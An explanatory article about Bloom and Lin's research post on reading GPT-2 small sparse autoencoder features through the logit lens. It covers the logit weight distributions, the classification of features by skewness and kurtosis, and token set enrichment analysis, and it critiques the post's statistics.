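# Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin's "Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens"

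## How a feature is projected onto the vocabulary, and what its dashboard shows

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* is a research post that Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin published on the forum LessWrong on 11 March 2024. It is a work of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its internal computation apart. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small auxiliary networks that break a language model's internal state into thousands of separate components, called features. Bloom and Lin wanted a quick way to find out how each feature affects the model's predictions. They multiply two weight matrices and study the statistics of the product, which requires no text and no run of the model.

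Bloom did the work in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, with support from the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Bloom and Lin call the result "an informal post" and say they picked the layer they analysed "for no particular reason". Bloom narrates much of the text in the first person, though the suggested citation lists both as authors. In the acknowledgements, Bloom thanks Lin for their ongoing collaboration and for his work on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the features.

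### GPT-2 small and its sparse autoencoders

The model under study is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers have long used as a standard test model. It predicts text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and many tokens begin with a space, so " cat" and "cat" are different tokens. The model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers act on this vector in turn, and each adds its output to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token, converts the residual stream into 50,257 scores called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

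GPT-2 has a tied embedding, meaning that it uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. The row that scores "cat" as the next token is also the vector that represents "cat" as input. A direction in the stream that aligns with this row could therefore be part of a prediction that "cat" comes next, or a trace of the "cat" that the model has just read. Some models do not have this ambiguity because they keep separate vectors for input and output. McCormick (2025) names Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 as examples.

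Single units inside a language model rarely have one clear meaning. In a small model that Anthropic researchers took apart, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, put this down to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many units. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature *i* is present in an internal vector **x**:

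f_i(**x**) = ReLU(W_e(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**_e)_i

Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features:

**x** ≈ **b**_d + Σ_i f_i(**x**) **d**_i

Here W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, **b**_d and **b**_e are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. The vector **d**_i is the feature's decoder direction, which is the same for every text. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Neither penalty involves the model's predictions, so Bricken and colleagues could use a feature's effect on those predictions to check whether the SAE had found anything real.

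Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for each layer, on 2 February 2024 in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The layer 8 SAE, which the March post analyses, has about 65 features active on an average token and accounts for 92.57% of the variance in the stream. Replacing the stream with this SAE's reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss from about 3.3 to 3.45, so the features miss something that the model uses. One reader of the release objected that a rise of 0.3, about the worst among the twelve SAEs, is roughly the difference in loss between a model of 410 million parameters and one of 2.8 billion. The comparison is loose because the losses were measured on different bodies of text, but Bloom agreed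 that the shortfall was a concern.

### From a decoder direction to 50,257 numbers

Because the decoder is a plain sum, one feature's share of the stream is easy to isolate. A feature that fires with activation *a* contributes the vector *a***d**_i. Suppose now that the remaining layers did not exist and the unembedding acted on the stream directly. The logit of a token *t* would be the dot product of the stream with that token's row, **u**_t. A dot product distributes over a sum, so the feature's own contribution to that logit is

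*a* × (**u**_t · **d**_i)

The quantity in brackets is the feature's logit weight for the token, and it does not depend on the text. Bloom and Lin call the list of these weights for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary the logit weight distribution. They write it as W_U W_dec[feature], where W_U is the unembedding and W_dec[feature] is the feature's decoder direction. A single matrix multiplication computes the distributions for every feature in the layer 8 SAE, giving about 1.2 billion weights.

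The formula omits the normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the stream just before the unembedding. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each. The subtraction and the learned scale are fixed linear operations, so one can fold them into the unembedding. One can't do the same with the division, because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at that moment. The division scales all of a feature's contributions at one position by the same factor. This keeps the order of the tokens in the distribution, but the size of the feature's effect on a particular text can't be calculated from the weights alone.

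In a toy example without normalisation, the residual stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a feature has decoder direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The four tokens start with equal logits, and the feature fires with activation 1.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Logit weight | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " mean" | (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 25% | 64% |
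| " variance" | (1, −1, 0.5) | 1 | 25% | 24% |
| " the" | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| " banana" | (−1, 2, −0.5) | −1 | 25% | 3% |

The softmax makes each probability proportional to *e* raised to the logit, so adding *x* to one logit and leaving the others alone multiplies that token's odds by *e*^*x*. If the feature had changed only the logit of " mean", its odds would have gone from 1 to 3 up to 7.4 to 3, a probability of 71%. The table has 64% because the feature raised " variance" as well. " variance" became slightly less likely despite its positive weight, because " mean" gained more. The ratio of the probability of " mean" to that of " the" grew by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and an activation of 2 would have made that factor *e*⁴, about 55. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. This is why Bricken and colleagues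 could shift each feature's weights so that the median is zero.

### Nearly exact in one layer, a lens at layer 8

How much of a feature's real effect these weights capture depends on what lies between the feature and the output. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, and their SAE decomposes the 512 neurons at the end of that layer. Only one more weight matrix, the final normalisation and the unembedding lie between those neurons and the logits. All of these steps are linear except the normalisation, for which the researchers substituted a linear approximation.

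One of Bricken and colleagues' examples is a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The feature's logit weights form a large hump around zero and a second, much smaller one far to the right, made up of Arabic characters and the byte fragments that combine into them. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the large hump is mostly interference. They thought the ideal weights there might all be exactly zero, which the model can't achieve with so many features sharing the space. They found a matching feature in a second model, trained from a different random start. Its Arabic tokens also formed a separate group on the right, but the weights in the central hump were largely uncorrelated between the two models.

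Even in this simple setting, Bricken and colleagues checked the weights against the model's behaviour. The weights could be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature might fire only where other features had already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely, or the linear approximation of the normalisation could be poor. When they removed the feature from the model's computation on real text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the results of both interventions agreed with the weights.

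The layer 8 SAE of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream just before layer 8 acts. Layers are numbered from zero, so eight have already run and four remain. Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so a feature's direction persists to the end, and the logit weights describe its direct effect there. But the remaining layers can also respond to the feature. A later layer may reinforce or cancel the direction, and an attention head may carry the information to another position in the text, where it affects a different prediction. These responses are part of the feature's total effect, but the projection leaves them out. Bloom and Lin acknowledge this gap among their limitations and warn against over-interpreting the weights.

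The logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, predates SAEs. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses of the right part of speech, and the guesses then converged on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. The proposed explanation was that each layer adds to its input, so the network has little reason to change its coordinate system along the way. A network that rotated its vectors at every layer could compute the same function, but its middle layers would produce gibberish under the lens.

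The same post gives an example of what the lens misses. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word all along, in a form that does not look like a prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens can fail outright on other model families, giving no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

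Bloom and Lin apply the logit lens to a single feature direction, independent of any text, whereas nostalgebraist applied it to the whole residual stream at a given token. Their result shows which tokens the feature generally tends to make more or less likely. Whether this tendency determines the model's prediction in a particular text depends on the other 60 or so features active at the same time.

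### Reading a dashboard

A list of 50,257 numbers for each of 24,576 features is too much for anyone to read, so researchers look at summaries. Anthropic's team built a web page for each of its features, called a feature dashboard. Callum McDougall wrote an open reproduction of the design, and Lin brought it to Neuronpedia, which had until then been a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to Neuronpedia's own history, Bloom's direction led to the decision in early 2024 to drop the game and serve researchers. Soon after Bloom's February release, Lin uploaded the first 3,000 or so features of each layer. By the time of the March post, Neuronpedia covered roughly 300,000 features (twelve SAEs of 24,576 features each, or 294,912). Two weeks later, *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported more than 600,000 dashboards, including some for SAEs by other researchers.

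A dashboard's input side shows the passages on which the feature fires most strongly and the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires at all. The output side shows a red and blue histogram of the logit weights and lists the ten highest and ten lowest tokens. Most pages also have a one-line explanation. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 writes it after seeing the feature's top activations. The explanation is therefore a guess about when the feature fires and isn't based on the logit weights. Some explanations also have a score out of 100 from a language model. Visitors can test the feature on new text, leave a comment, or add the feature to a public list.

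Bloom and Lin use feature 6649 as an example of an ordinary case. Its histogram looks like a bell curve with a few outliers. The outliers at the top are related words that suggest a statistics theme. The tokens at the bottom have no evident connection, which Bloom and Lin say is usual. The Arabic feature's histogram has the same shape, with most weights near zero and a small group of meaningful tokens far to the right. For features like these, the list of top tokens is informative because the tokens that matter have the highest weights.

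These pages are still online and have changed little in substance. In 2026, the Neuronpedia page for feature 9007, from the same SAE, shows the ten tokens at each end of the logit weight distribution, the density (0.311%) and the automatic explanations. It also has newer controls for steering the model with the feature or requesting a new explanation from a current model. The top ten tokens all begin with a quotation mark, followed in most cases by other punctuation, so the feature's effect on the output is easy to see, but the explanations mention adjectives. Bloom's twelve SAEs are now a small part of the site, which according to Neuronpedia offers search over 50 million features and similar vectors, most of them from much newer models than GPT-2.

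The short list of tokens is not enough to interpret feature 4467. Its Neuronpedia page lists the top tokens as "nor", "facebook", "sorry", "subject", "cause", "united", "reply", "john", "else" and "negative", with weights from 1.32 down to 1.15. The bottom tokens are " Clause", " Coalition", " Labour", " Gul" and six others, with weights between −0.94 and −0.81. No topic connects either group. The top ten are all in lower case with no leading space, and the bottom ten are all capitalised with a leading space. Twenty tokens out of 50,257 are too few to show which of these two properties matters, or whether the pattern holds beyond the extremes.

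To work out what feature 4467 does, Bloom and Lin went back to the full distribution and plotted separate histograms for tokens that begin with a space and tokens that do not. The tokens without a space generally scored higher. The feature raises the logits of this very large, unremarkable class of tokens, each by a moderate amount, and the ten names at the top are the members that happened to score highest. Bloom and Lin call it a "partition feature" because it divides the vocabulary in two.

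The automatic explanations for feature 4467 are "paragraph separators that come in pairs" and "numerical values or dates within the text". Neither mentions spaces, but the first may still be a fair description of the inputs that activate the feature, since the token after a paragraph break normally has no space in front of it.

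## Classes of feature by the shape of the distribution

Bloom and Lin recognised feature 4467 as a partition feature by splitting its histogram in two, but doing this by eye for all 24,576 features would take too long. To find other unusual features, they summarise each logit weight distribution by its standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. They take this approach, and most of their names for the resulting classes, from a study of single neurons published two months earlier.

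### Three statistics

Let *w*_t be a feature's logit weight for token *t*, *N* the number of tokens (50,257) and *μ* the mean of the weights. Then:

Standard deviation: *σ* = √( (1/*N*) Σ_t (*w*_t − *μ*)² )

Skewness: (1/*N*) Σ_t ((*w*_t − *μ*)/*σ*)³

Kurtosis: (1/*N*) Σ_t ((*w*_t − *μ*)/*σ*)⁴

The standard deviation measures how widely a feature's logit weights are spread. A feature with a high standard deviation moves the logits of many tokens apart, or moves a few of them very far. Doubling every weight doubles the standard deviation but doesn't change the skewness or kurtosis. Adding the same number to every weight changes none of the three.

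Skewness measures asymmetry. Cubing each token's deviation from the mean preserves its sign and gives distant tokens much more weight than near ones. A positive value usually means that a minority of tokens sits well above the rest, and a negative value that a minority sits well below. Sliding the whole histogram left or right does not change skewness, so Bloom and Lin are speaking loosely when they describe it as how "shifted" a distribution is.

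Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, on either side. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its spread. A distribution with two humps and nothing beyond them has a lower value, and one with a few extreme outliers has a higher value. Suppose ten tokens lie ten standard deviations above the mean. They make up 0.02% of the vocabulary and account for about 2% of the variance. They add 0.2 to the skewness but 2 to the kurtosis. Kurtosis is therefore the statistic to use for finding features that act strongly on a few tokens.

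### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

In the earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues investigated whether separately trained models end up with the same neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward block. When it fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so one can multiply that vector by the unembedding, as Bloom and Lin do with a decoder direction.

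For each of two sizes of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through five models trained from different random starts and searched for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every model. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best match in each of the other models exceeded a baseline, computed from random mixtures of neurons in the same layer, by more than 0.5, though they say that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

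They then projected the universal neurons onto the vocabulary, split the results by properties of the tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit, and found three recurring patterns. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and leave most others roughly unchanged. Suppression neurons instead lower the logits of a coherent set, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two groups, raising the logits of one and lowering those of the other. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not.

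The shape of the distribution is enough to detect all three patterns automatically. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, because most tokens stay near zero and a few lie far from it, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. Partition neurons affect most of the vocabulary, so they have high variance. By these measures, almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belong to one of the three types.

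Gurnee and colleagues also computed the statistics for every neuron in the five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where suppression neurons suddenly become the more common type. They showed this change by plotting the skew of neurons with a kurtosis above 10 in the last four layers. Because the tied embedding could have produced this pattern, they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

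Oddly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year. The researchers guess that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens combine into a better calibrated estimate. If so, a strongly negative weight for a token is not evidence that the token is out of place in the text.

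Later work supports the view that universal neurons are important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they emerge early in training and mostly stay universal from one checkpoint to the next. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions, while zeroing all the other neurons had very little effect.

### The classes at layer 8

Bloom and Lin plotted every feature of the layer 8 SAE as a point, with skewness on one axis and the logarithm of kurtosis on the other, and coloured the points by standard deviation. They then looked at features from different regions of the plot. Their summary lists three classes of feature, but the body of the post describes four:

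| Class | Criterion | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, generally with low standard deviation | Specific tokens or small sets, such as closing brackets and closing quotation marks |
| Partition | High standard deviation, right skew, low kurtosis | Most of the vocabulary, split by leading space and capital letter |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Interpretable sets, such as digits, words in capitals and verbs of one form |
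| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Perhaps a more specific set than a partition feature lowers |

The summary doesn't list local context features separately because it counts them as prediction features, which it says range from those that promote tokens with a closing bracket to those that promote all present tense verbs. The body gives the features that promote the smallest sets of tokens their own class, in the top right corner of the plot, where skewness and kurtosis are both high. Feature 9007, whose top ten tokens all begin with a quotation mark, looks like a member. The name "local context" presumably refers to the unclosed bracket or quotation that the model has to track.

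In Bloom's judgement, the best examples of partition features have two clearly separate humps. The humps correspond to combinations of whether the token starts with a space and whether it is capitalised, and the combination differs between features. Bloom and Lin found this somewhat surprising, but it makes sense for a model that predicts text. Before choosing a word, the model has to determine whether a new word is starting, and whether that word begins a sentence or is a name.

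The scheme's only numerical criterion is the range from 0.03 to 0.07 for the standard deviation. Anyone applying the scheme to another SAE would have to find a new range, because the standard deviation depends on the length of the decoder direction and on whether the learned scale of the final normalisation is folded into the unembedding.

The word "suppression" also means different things in the two works. Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons have high kurtosis because they push a small set of tokens far down and leave the rest alone. The suppression features in the post have low kurtosis, so they cannot do this. A feature that behaved like the parenthesis neuron, with high kurtosis and negative skew, would fit none of the four descriptions well. It would have the high kurtosis of a local context feature but sit on the opposite side of the plot.

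### Why partition and suppression features are hard to separate

An idealised case shows where the low kurtosis comes from. It is an illustration and does not describe any measured feature. Suppose that a feature gives one weight to a fraction *p* of the tokens and a lower weight to all the others. The size of the gap between the two weights affects only the standard deviation. The other two statistics depend on *p* alone:

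Skewness = (1 − 2*p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Kurtosis = 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3

About 34% of GPT-2's tokens have no leading space. A feature that promotes exactly these tokens has a skewness of about 0.67 and a kurtosis of about 1.45. This matches the post's description of partition features as right-skewed with low kurtosis. A feature that promotes only the 2,775 all-capitals tokens, 5.5% of the vocabulary, has a skewness of about 3.9 and a kurtosis of about 16. Kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, when the smaller of the two groups, promoted or not promoted, is less than about 21% of the vocabulary.

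Reversing the first feature, so that it promotes the 66% of tokens that begin with a space, changes the skewness to −0.67 and leaves the kurtosis at 1.45. The post's criterion for a suppression feature is negative skew with low kurtosis, so the reversed feature would count as one, even though it divides the vocabulary in the same way as before. So would an idealised version of Gurnee and colleagues' example of a partition neuron, which promotes tokens with a leading space.

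Raising the logits of 66% of the tokens by some amount has exactly the same effect as lowering the other 34% by that amount, because only differences between logits affect the output probabilities. Such a feature can therefore be described equally well as promoting one group or suppressing the other. The sign of the skewness shows which group is smaller, and calling one feature a partition feature and its mirror image a suppression feature is a naming convention.

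Bloom writes, "I don't know if there's a clear boundary" between partition and suppression features, and suggests that suppression features may be partition features that are more specific to a context and lower a narrower set of tokens. The summary also calls them more asymmetric than partition features. In the idealised case, narrowing the lowered set from 34% to 20% of the vocabulary moves the skewness from −0.67 to −1.5 and the kurtosis from 1.45 to 3.25. Narrowing it to 5.5% gives −3.9 and 16, which are similar to the values for suppression neurons in the earlier study. Both statistics change smoothly as the set narrows, and the formulas contain no threshold separating the two classes.

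Real weights are also scattered around each group's typical value, which brings the classes closer together. Suppose the scatter is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let *r* be the share of the total variance that comes from the gap between the groups. The scatter multiplies the skewness by *r*^(3/2) and the distance of the kurtosis from 3 by *r*². The table, again an illustration, gives the results for four features.

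| Tokens promoted | Gap between groups | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% without a leading space | 2 | 1.38 | 0.22 | 2.65 |
| 66% with a leading space | 2 | 1.38 | −0.22 | 2.65 |
| 5.5% in capitals | 2 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 3.39 |
| Ten tokens | 10 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 4.91 |

Three of these features have almost the same skewness, though one divides the vocabulary and another acts on ten tokens. Kurtosis and standard deviation distinguish them, which is a good reason to use all three statistics together. With a gap of only 2, however, the first feature's histogram has a single hump and a kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution, so a weak partition feature could easily be mistaken for an ordinary one.

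Bloom and Lin did not count the features in each class or set exact thresholds, and they list both as limitations. Sharp thresholds may not exist. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used different measures on a layer of the larger model Gemma 2 9B and found continuous distributions with no natural cutoff. Bloom and Lin publish scatterplots and box plots of skewness and kurtosis for the other layers but do not analyse them in detail, so it is unclear whether SAE features show the shift from prediction to suppression that Gurnee and colleagues found in neurons.

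Even perfect thresholds could not identify which tokens a feature promotes, because shuffling its 50,257 weights among the tokens would leave all three statistics unchanged. In the idealised case, a feature that promoted the 16,777 tokens beginning with a capital letter would have a skewness of 0.70 and a kurtosis of 1.50, close to the values for a feature that promotes tokens without a leading space. To tell these two features apart, one has to check which tokens have the high weights.

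## Testing which sets of tokens a feature promotes

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin propose token set enrichment analysis (TSEA), a way to check which tokens have high logit weights for each of thousands of features at once. It tests whether a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as all tokens in capitals, ranks unusually high or low among a feature's logit weights. They borrowed the method from genomics, where researchers have the same problem with long ranked lists of genes.

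### Gene set enrichment analysis

Biologists often compare gene activity in two groups of samples, such as muscle from people with and without diabetes. They can rank thousands of genes by how much their activity differs between the groups, but the ranking does not explain the difference. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues described the drawbacks of reading only the top of the list in *Gene set enrichment analysis* (2005). There may be no single gene that differs enough to pass a statistical test, or many that pass but have no common theme. A modest change across a group of cooperating genes can also matter more than a large change in one. In the diabetes data, an early version of their method detected reduced activity in the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, part of how cells obtain energy, although the average drop was only 20% per gene.

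Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) starts from sets that biologists have already defined, such as all the genes in one metabolic pathway. For each set, a program goes down the ranked list and keeps a running sum, which rises at every gene in the set and falls at every other gene. The enrichment score is the running sum's value at its furthest point from zero. To see what scores chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffle the samples' labels, such as "diabetic" and "healthy", then rank the genes again and recompute the score. Comparing the real score with many shuffled ones gives a p-value. Because researchers test many sets at once (the first public catalogue had 1,325), they then adjust for the size of each set and estimate the false discovery rate, the probability that a result with a given score is a false positive.

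In the early version, every gene in the set raised the sum by the same amount. This gave high scores to some sets that cluster in the middle of the list and so are unrelated to the difference under study. When Subramanian and colleagues compared cells from men and women, a set related to receptors on immune cells got a p-value of 0.023 even though it wasn't concentrated at the top. They changed the method so that genes with a stronger correlation raise the sum more, and the p-value rose to 0.54. A set of genes related to X chromosome inactivation, which should differ between the sexes, remained significant.

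### The running sum over tokens

TSEA replaces the genes with GPT-2's tokens and ranks them by a feature's logit weight. Suppose there are *N* tokens and *m* of them are in the set. With equal steps, each token in the set adds 1/*m* to the running sum and each other token subtracts 1/(*N* − *m*), so the sum returns to zero at the end of the list. In this example, there are ten tokens, and the three in the set have ranks 1, 2 and 4.

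| Rank | In the set? | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1/3 | 0.333 |
| 2 | Yes | +1/3 | 0.667 |
| 3 | No | −1/7 | 0.524 |
| 4 | Yes | +1/3 | **0.857** |
| 5 | No | −1/7 | 0.714 |
| 6 | No | −1/7 | 0.571 |
| 7 | No | −1/7 | 0.429 |
| 8 | No | −1/7 | 0.286 |
| 9 | No | −1/7 | 0.143 |
| 10 | No | −1/7 | 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.857. It would be 1 if the set held the top three ranks and −1 if it held the bottom three. The example also shows the fault in the early version of GSEA. If the set held ranks 4, 5 and 6, the sum would fall to −0.429 and then climb to 0.571, a fairly high score for three tokens in the middle of the list.

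*SomaModules*, a later paper on enrichment in protein data, gives the steps in a general form that covers both versions. If *r*_t is the ranking score of an item *t* in the set *S*, that item adds

|*r*_t|^*p* / Σ_{s∈S} |*r*_s|^*p*

Setting *p* to 0 gives equal steps, and setting it to 1 makes each step proportional to the size of the ranking score. If the three tokens in the example had logit weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the steps with *p* set to 1 would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The running sum would peak at 0.9 on the second token, and the third token would have little effect.

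Bloom and Lin describe the walk down the list but do not give the size of the steps. Their code is part of SAELens, a software library for training and analysing SAEs. The library's documentation by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *SAELens*, still lists a tutorial notebook with the same title as the post. The Korean blogger 이게될까 (2024), in *SAE tutorial*, reproduces the notebook's code, which passes the logit weights to the scoring function with the comment "use the logit weight values as our rankings over tokens". This is compatible with either kind of step.

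Neither version of the score depends on the overall size of a feature's effect. Multiplying all the feature's logit weights by ten changes neither the ranks nor any token's share of the total, so the score stays the same. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how consistently the feature ranks the set's members above other tokens, although Bloom and Lin describe it as an indication of how strongly the feature promotes the set.

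### Sets, plots and missing p-values

Bloom and Lin built their sets in three ways. They used text patterns to pick out tokens by spelling. They used a part-of-speech tagger from NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit, to build sets of verbs. They took the 300 most common boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names from a Python package of American first names. The table gives the first two groups of sets.

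| Set | Number of tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a space | 33,135 | " token" |
| Starts with a capital letter | 16,777 | "Token" |
| All capitals | 2,775 | " TOKEN" |
| All digits | 1,691 | " 111" |
| Punctuation | 529 | " )" |
| Past participles | 2,007 | " pledged" |
| Verbs in the "-ing" form | 1,873 | " having" |
| Verbs in the base form | 413 | " take" |
| Past tense verbs | 216 | " remained" |

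The notebook has other sets, including numbers of one to four digits, positive and negative words, and the decades from the 1910s to the 2010s. Its pattern for punctuation appears to wrongly leave out " )", the post's own example of a punctuation token. The pattern rejects any token that contains a letter, and GPT-2's vocabulary file writes a leading space as the letter Ġ.

Bloom and Lin scored only the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, about a fifth of the SAE, to keep the plots manageable. This excluded suppression features, which have negative skew, although the running sum can in principle detect a set of tokens at the bottom of the list as easily as one at the top.

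Bloom and Lin present the scores in Manhattan plots, a format from genetics in which every point is one test. Geneticists plot −log₁₀ of the p-value on the vertical axis, so the smallest p-values are at the top. The post describes its axis as −log₁₀ of the enrichment score, which is probably a slip, because the enrichment score is not a p-value and a strong result has a score near 1. On that axis, a score of 0.857 would appear at 0.07 and a weak score of 0.1 would appear at 1. The scatterplots in 이게될까's copy of the notebook use −ln(1 − score) instead, which puts 0.857 at 1.95 and 0.1 at 0.11. This formula also makes strong suppression hard to see, since a score of −1 would appear at only −0.69.

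Bloom and Lin call the raised points statistically significant, but they did not calculate p-values or correct for the number of tests. They write that this level of rigour is not appropriate at such an early stage, and that they skipped the false discovery rate because they were short of time. Instead of setting a threshold, they label the three highest features for each set. Five spelling sets and 5,000 features make 25,000 tests, so a conventional cutoff of p < 0.05 would produce about 1,250 false positives if no feature were really connected with any set.

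Calculating a meaningful p-value would also be harder than in genetics, because a feature has no samples whose labels one could shuffle. One could instead compare the real set with random sets of tokens of the same size. Subramanian and colleagues allow the equivalent for small genetic studies but warn that it ignores correlations between genes and may lead to false positives. Tokens have similar correlations, because related tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space, often have similar rows in the unembedding.

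A rough calculation shows that a set could pass this test easily. With equal steps, the running sum's largest distance from zero averages about 0.06 for a random set of 216 tokens, the size of the past tense set. A score of 0.18 would be significant even after a strict correction for 20,000 tests, one for each pairing of four verb sets with 5,000 features. Any set whose members have something in common might reach that score for many features, so passing the test would be weak evidence about what a feature does.

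Bloom and Lin also noticed that some sets scored higher than others across many features. Set size could be the cause, but this is less likely because base-form verbs scored lower than some other verb sets, including a smaller one. Bloom suspects that the way GPT-2 splits text into tokens may be responsible but is not sure. Whatever the cause, the same score can be ordinary for one set and exceptional for another. GSEA's adjustment for set size would not fix this if size is not the cause.

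### Capitals and verbs

Without a threshold, the only way to judge the method is to inspect the features it picks out. Bloom and Lin examined five, comparing each score with the full distribution of logit weights and, for some, with the texts on which the feature fires.

Feature 89 scored highly for tokens in capitals. The top tokens on its dashboard all consist of a space and two capital letters, but when Bloom and Lin plotted the all-capitals tokens separately from the rest, they found that the feature promotes many tokens in capitals, not only those with two letters. In text from Neuronpedia, the feature also seems to improve the model's predictions just before words in capitals that do not fit the two-letter pattern.

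This is the clearest case in which the test showed the dashboard to be misleading. As with feature 4467, the dashboard displays only the ten most extreme tokens from a much larger set. A feature that promoted only part of the set would have scored much lower. If half of the set held the top ranks and the other half were scattered at random, the score with equal steps would be about 0.5. Still, the score alone can't identify the right description, because a feature for two-letter tokens would also raise the score of the larger set that contains them. The separate histogram and the text examples ruled out that narrower description.

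Feature 5382 had the highest enrichment score, for verbs in the "-ing" form. Here the dashboard is consistent with the score, as the top ten tokens are verbs ending in "-ing" and Bloom could identify no more specific theme. However, the histogram showed some members of the set far to the left, among the tokens that the feature does not promote. These included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the tagger had labelled as verbs. NLTK's tagger uses the surrounding sentence to decide a word's part of speech, but isolated tokens have no surrounding sentence.

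The apparent errors of feature 5382 were therefore errors in the set. If the feature simply promoted tokens that end in "ing", "String" should have been near the top with the verbs. Its low position suggests that the feature promotes tokens by grammatical form rather than spelling. The score could not have revealed this, because errors in the set and errors in the feature lower it in the same way.

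Feature 18006 scored highly for two sets, past participles and past tense verbs. A single tendency to promote verbs that refer to the past explains these scores better than two separate tendencies, because most English verbs use the same word for both forms. For example, "pledged" is a past tense verb in "they pledged money" and a participle in "they have pledged money", but the token is the same in both.

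Testing whether the feature prefers one form would require verbs whose forms differ, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen". Bloom suggests this comparison but does not carry it out, and calls the result a cautionary tale about how to choose sets. Geneticists have a related problem when several pathways share genes. Subramanian and colleagues deal with it by extracting the leading-edge subset, the members of a set that come at or before the peak of the running sum. In cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene, they compared these subsets for three signalling pathways. The subsets had 16, 11 and 13 genes, and all three included the same four genes, which suggested that one shared process was behind the three scores. Researchers could use the same technique in TSEA when two sets share tokens.

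### Boys' names and girls' names

Bloom remarks that many features in GPT-2 small seem "fairly sexist", which made names an interesting case. Bloom and Lin drew a scatterplot instead of a Manhattan plot, with each feature's score for boys' names on one axis and for girls' names on the other. Features that scored highly for both could be features for names in general. Features far from the diagonal favoured one sex, and more of them favoured girls' names than boys'.

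The second set is a control. A high score for boys' names could mean that a feature promotes boys' names in particular or names in general, and comparing it with the score for girls' names can show which. Because the comparison is relative, a feature can be labeled even when both scores are high. The code in 이게될까's copy labels a feature when its two transformed scores differ by more than 2.9, so one score must be at least about 18 times as far from 1 as the other. Scores of 0.99 and 0.80 would meet this threshold.

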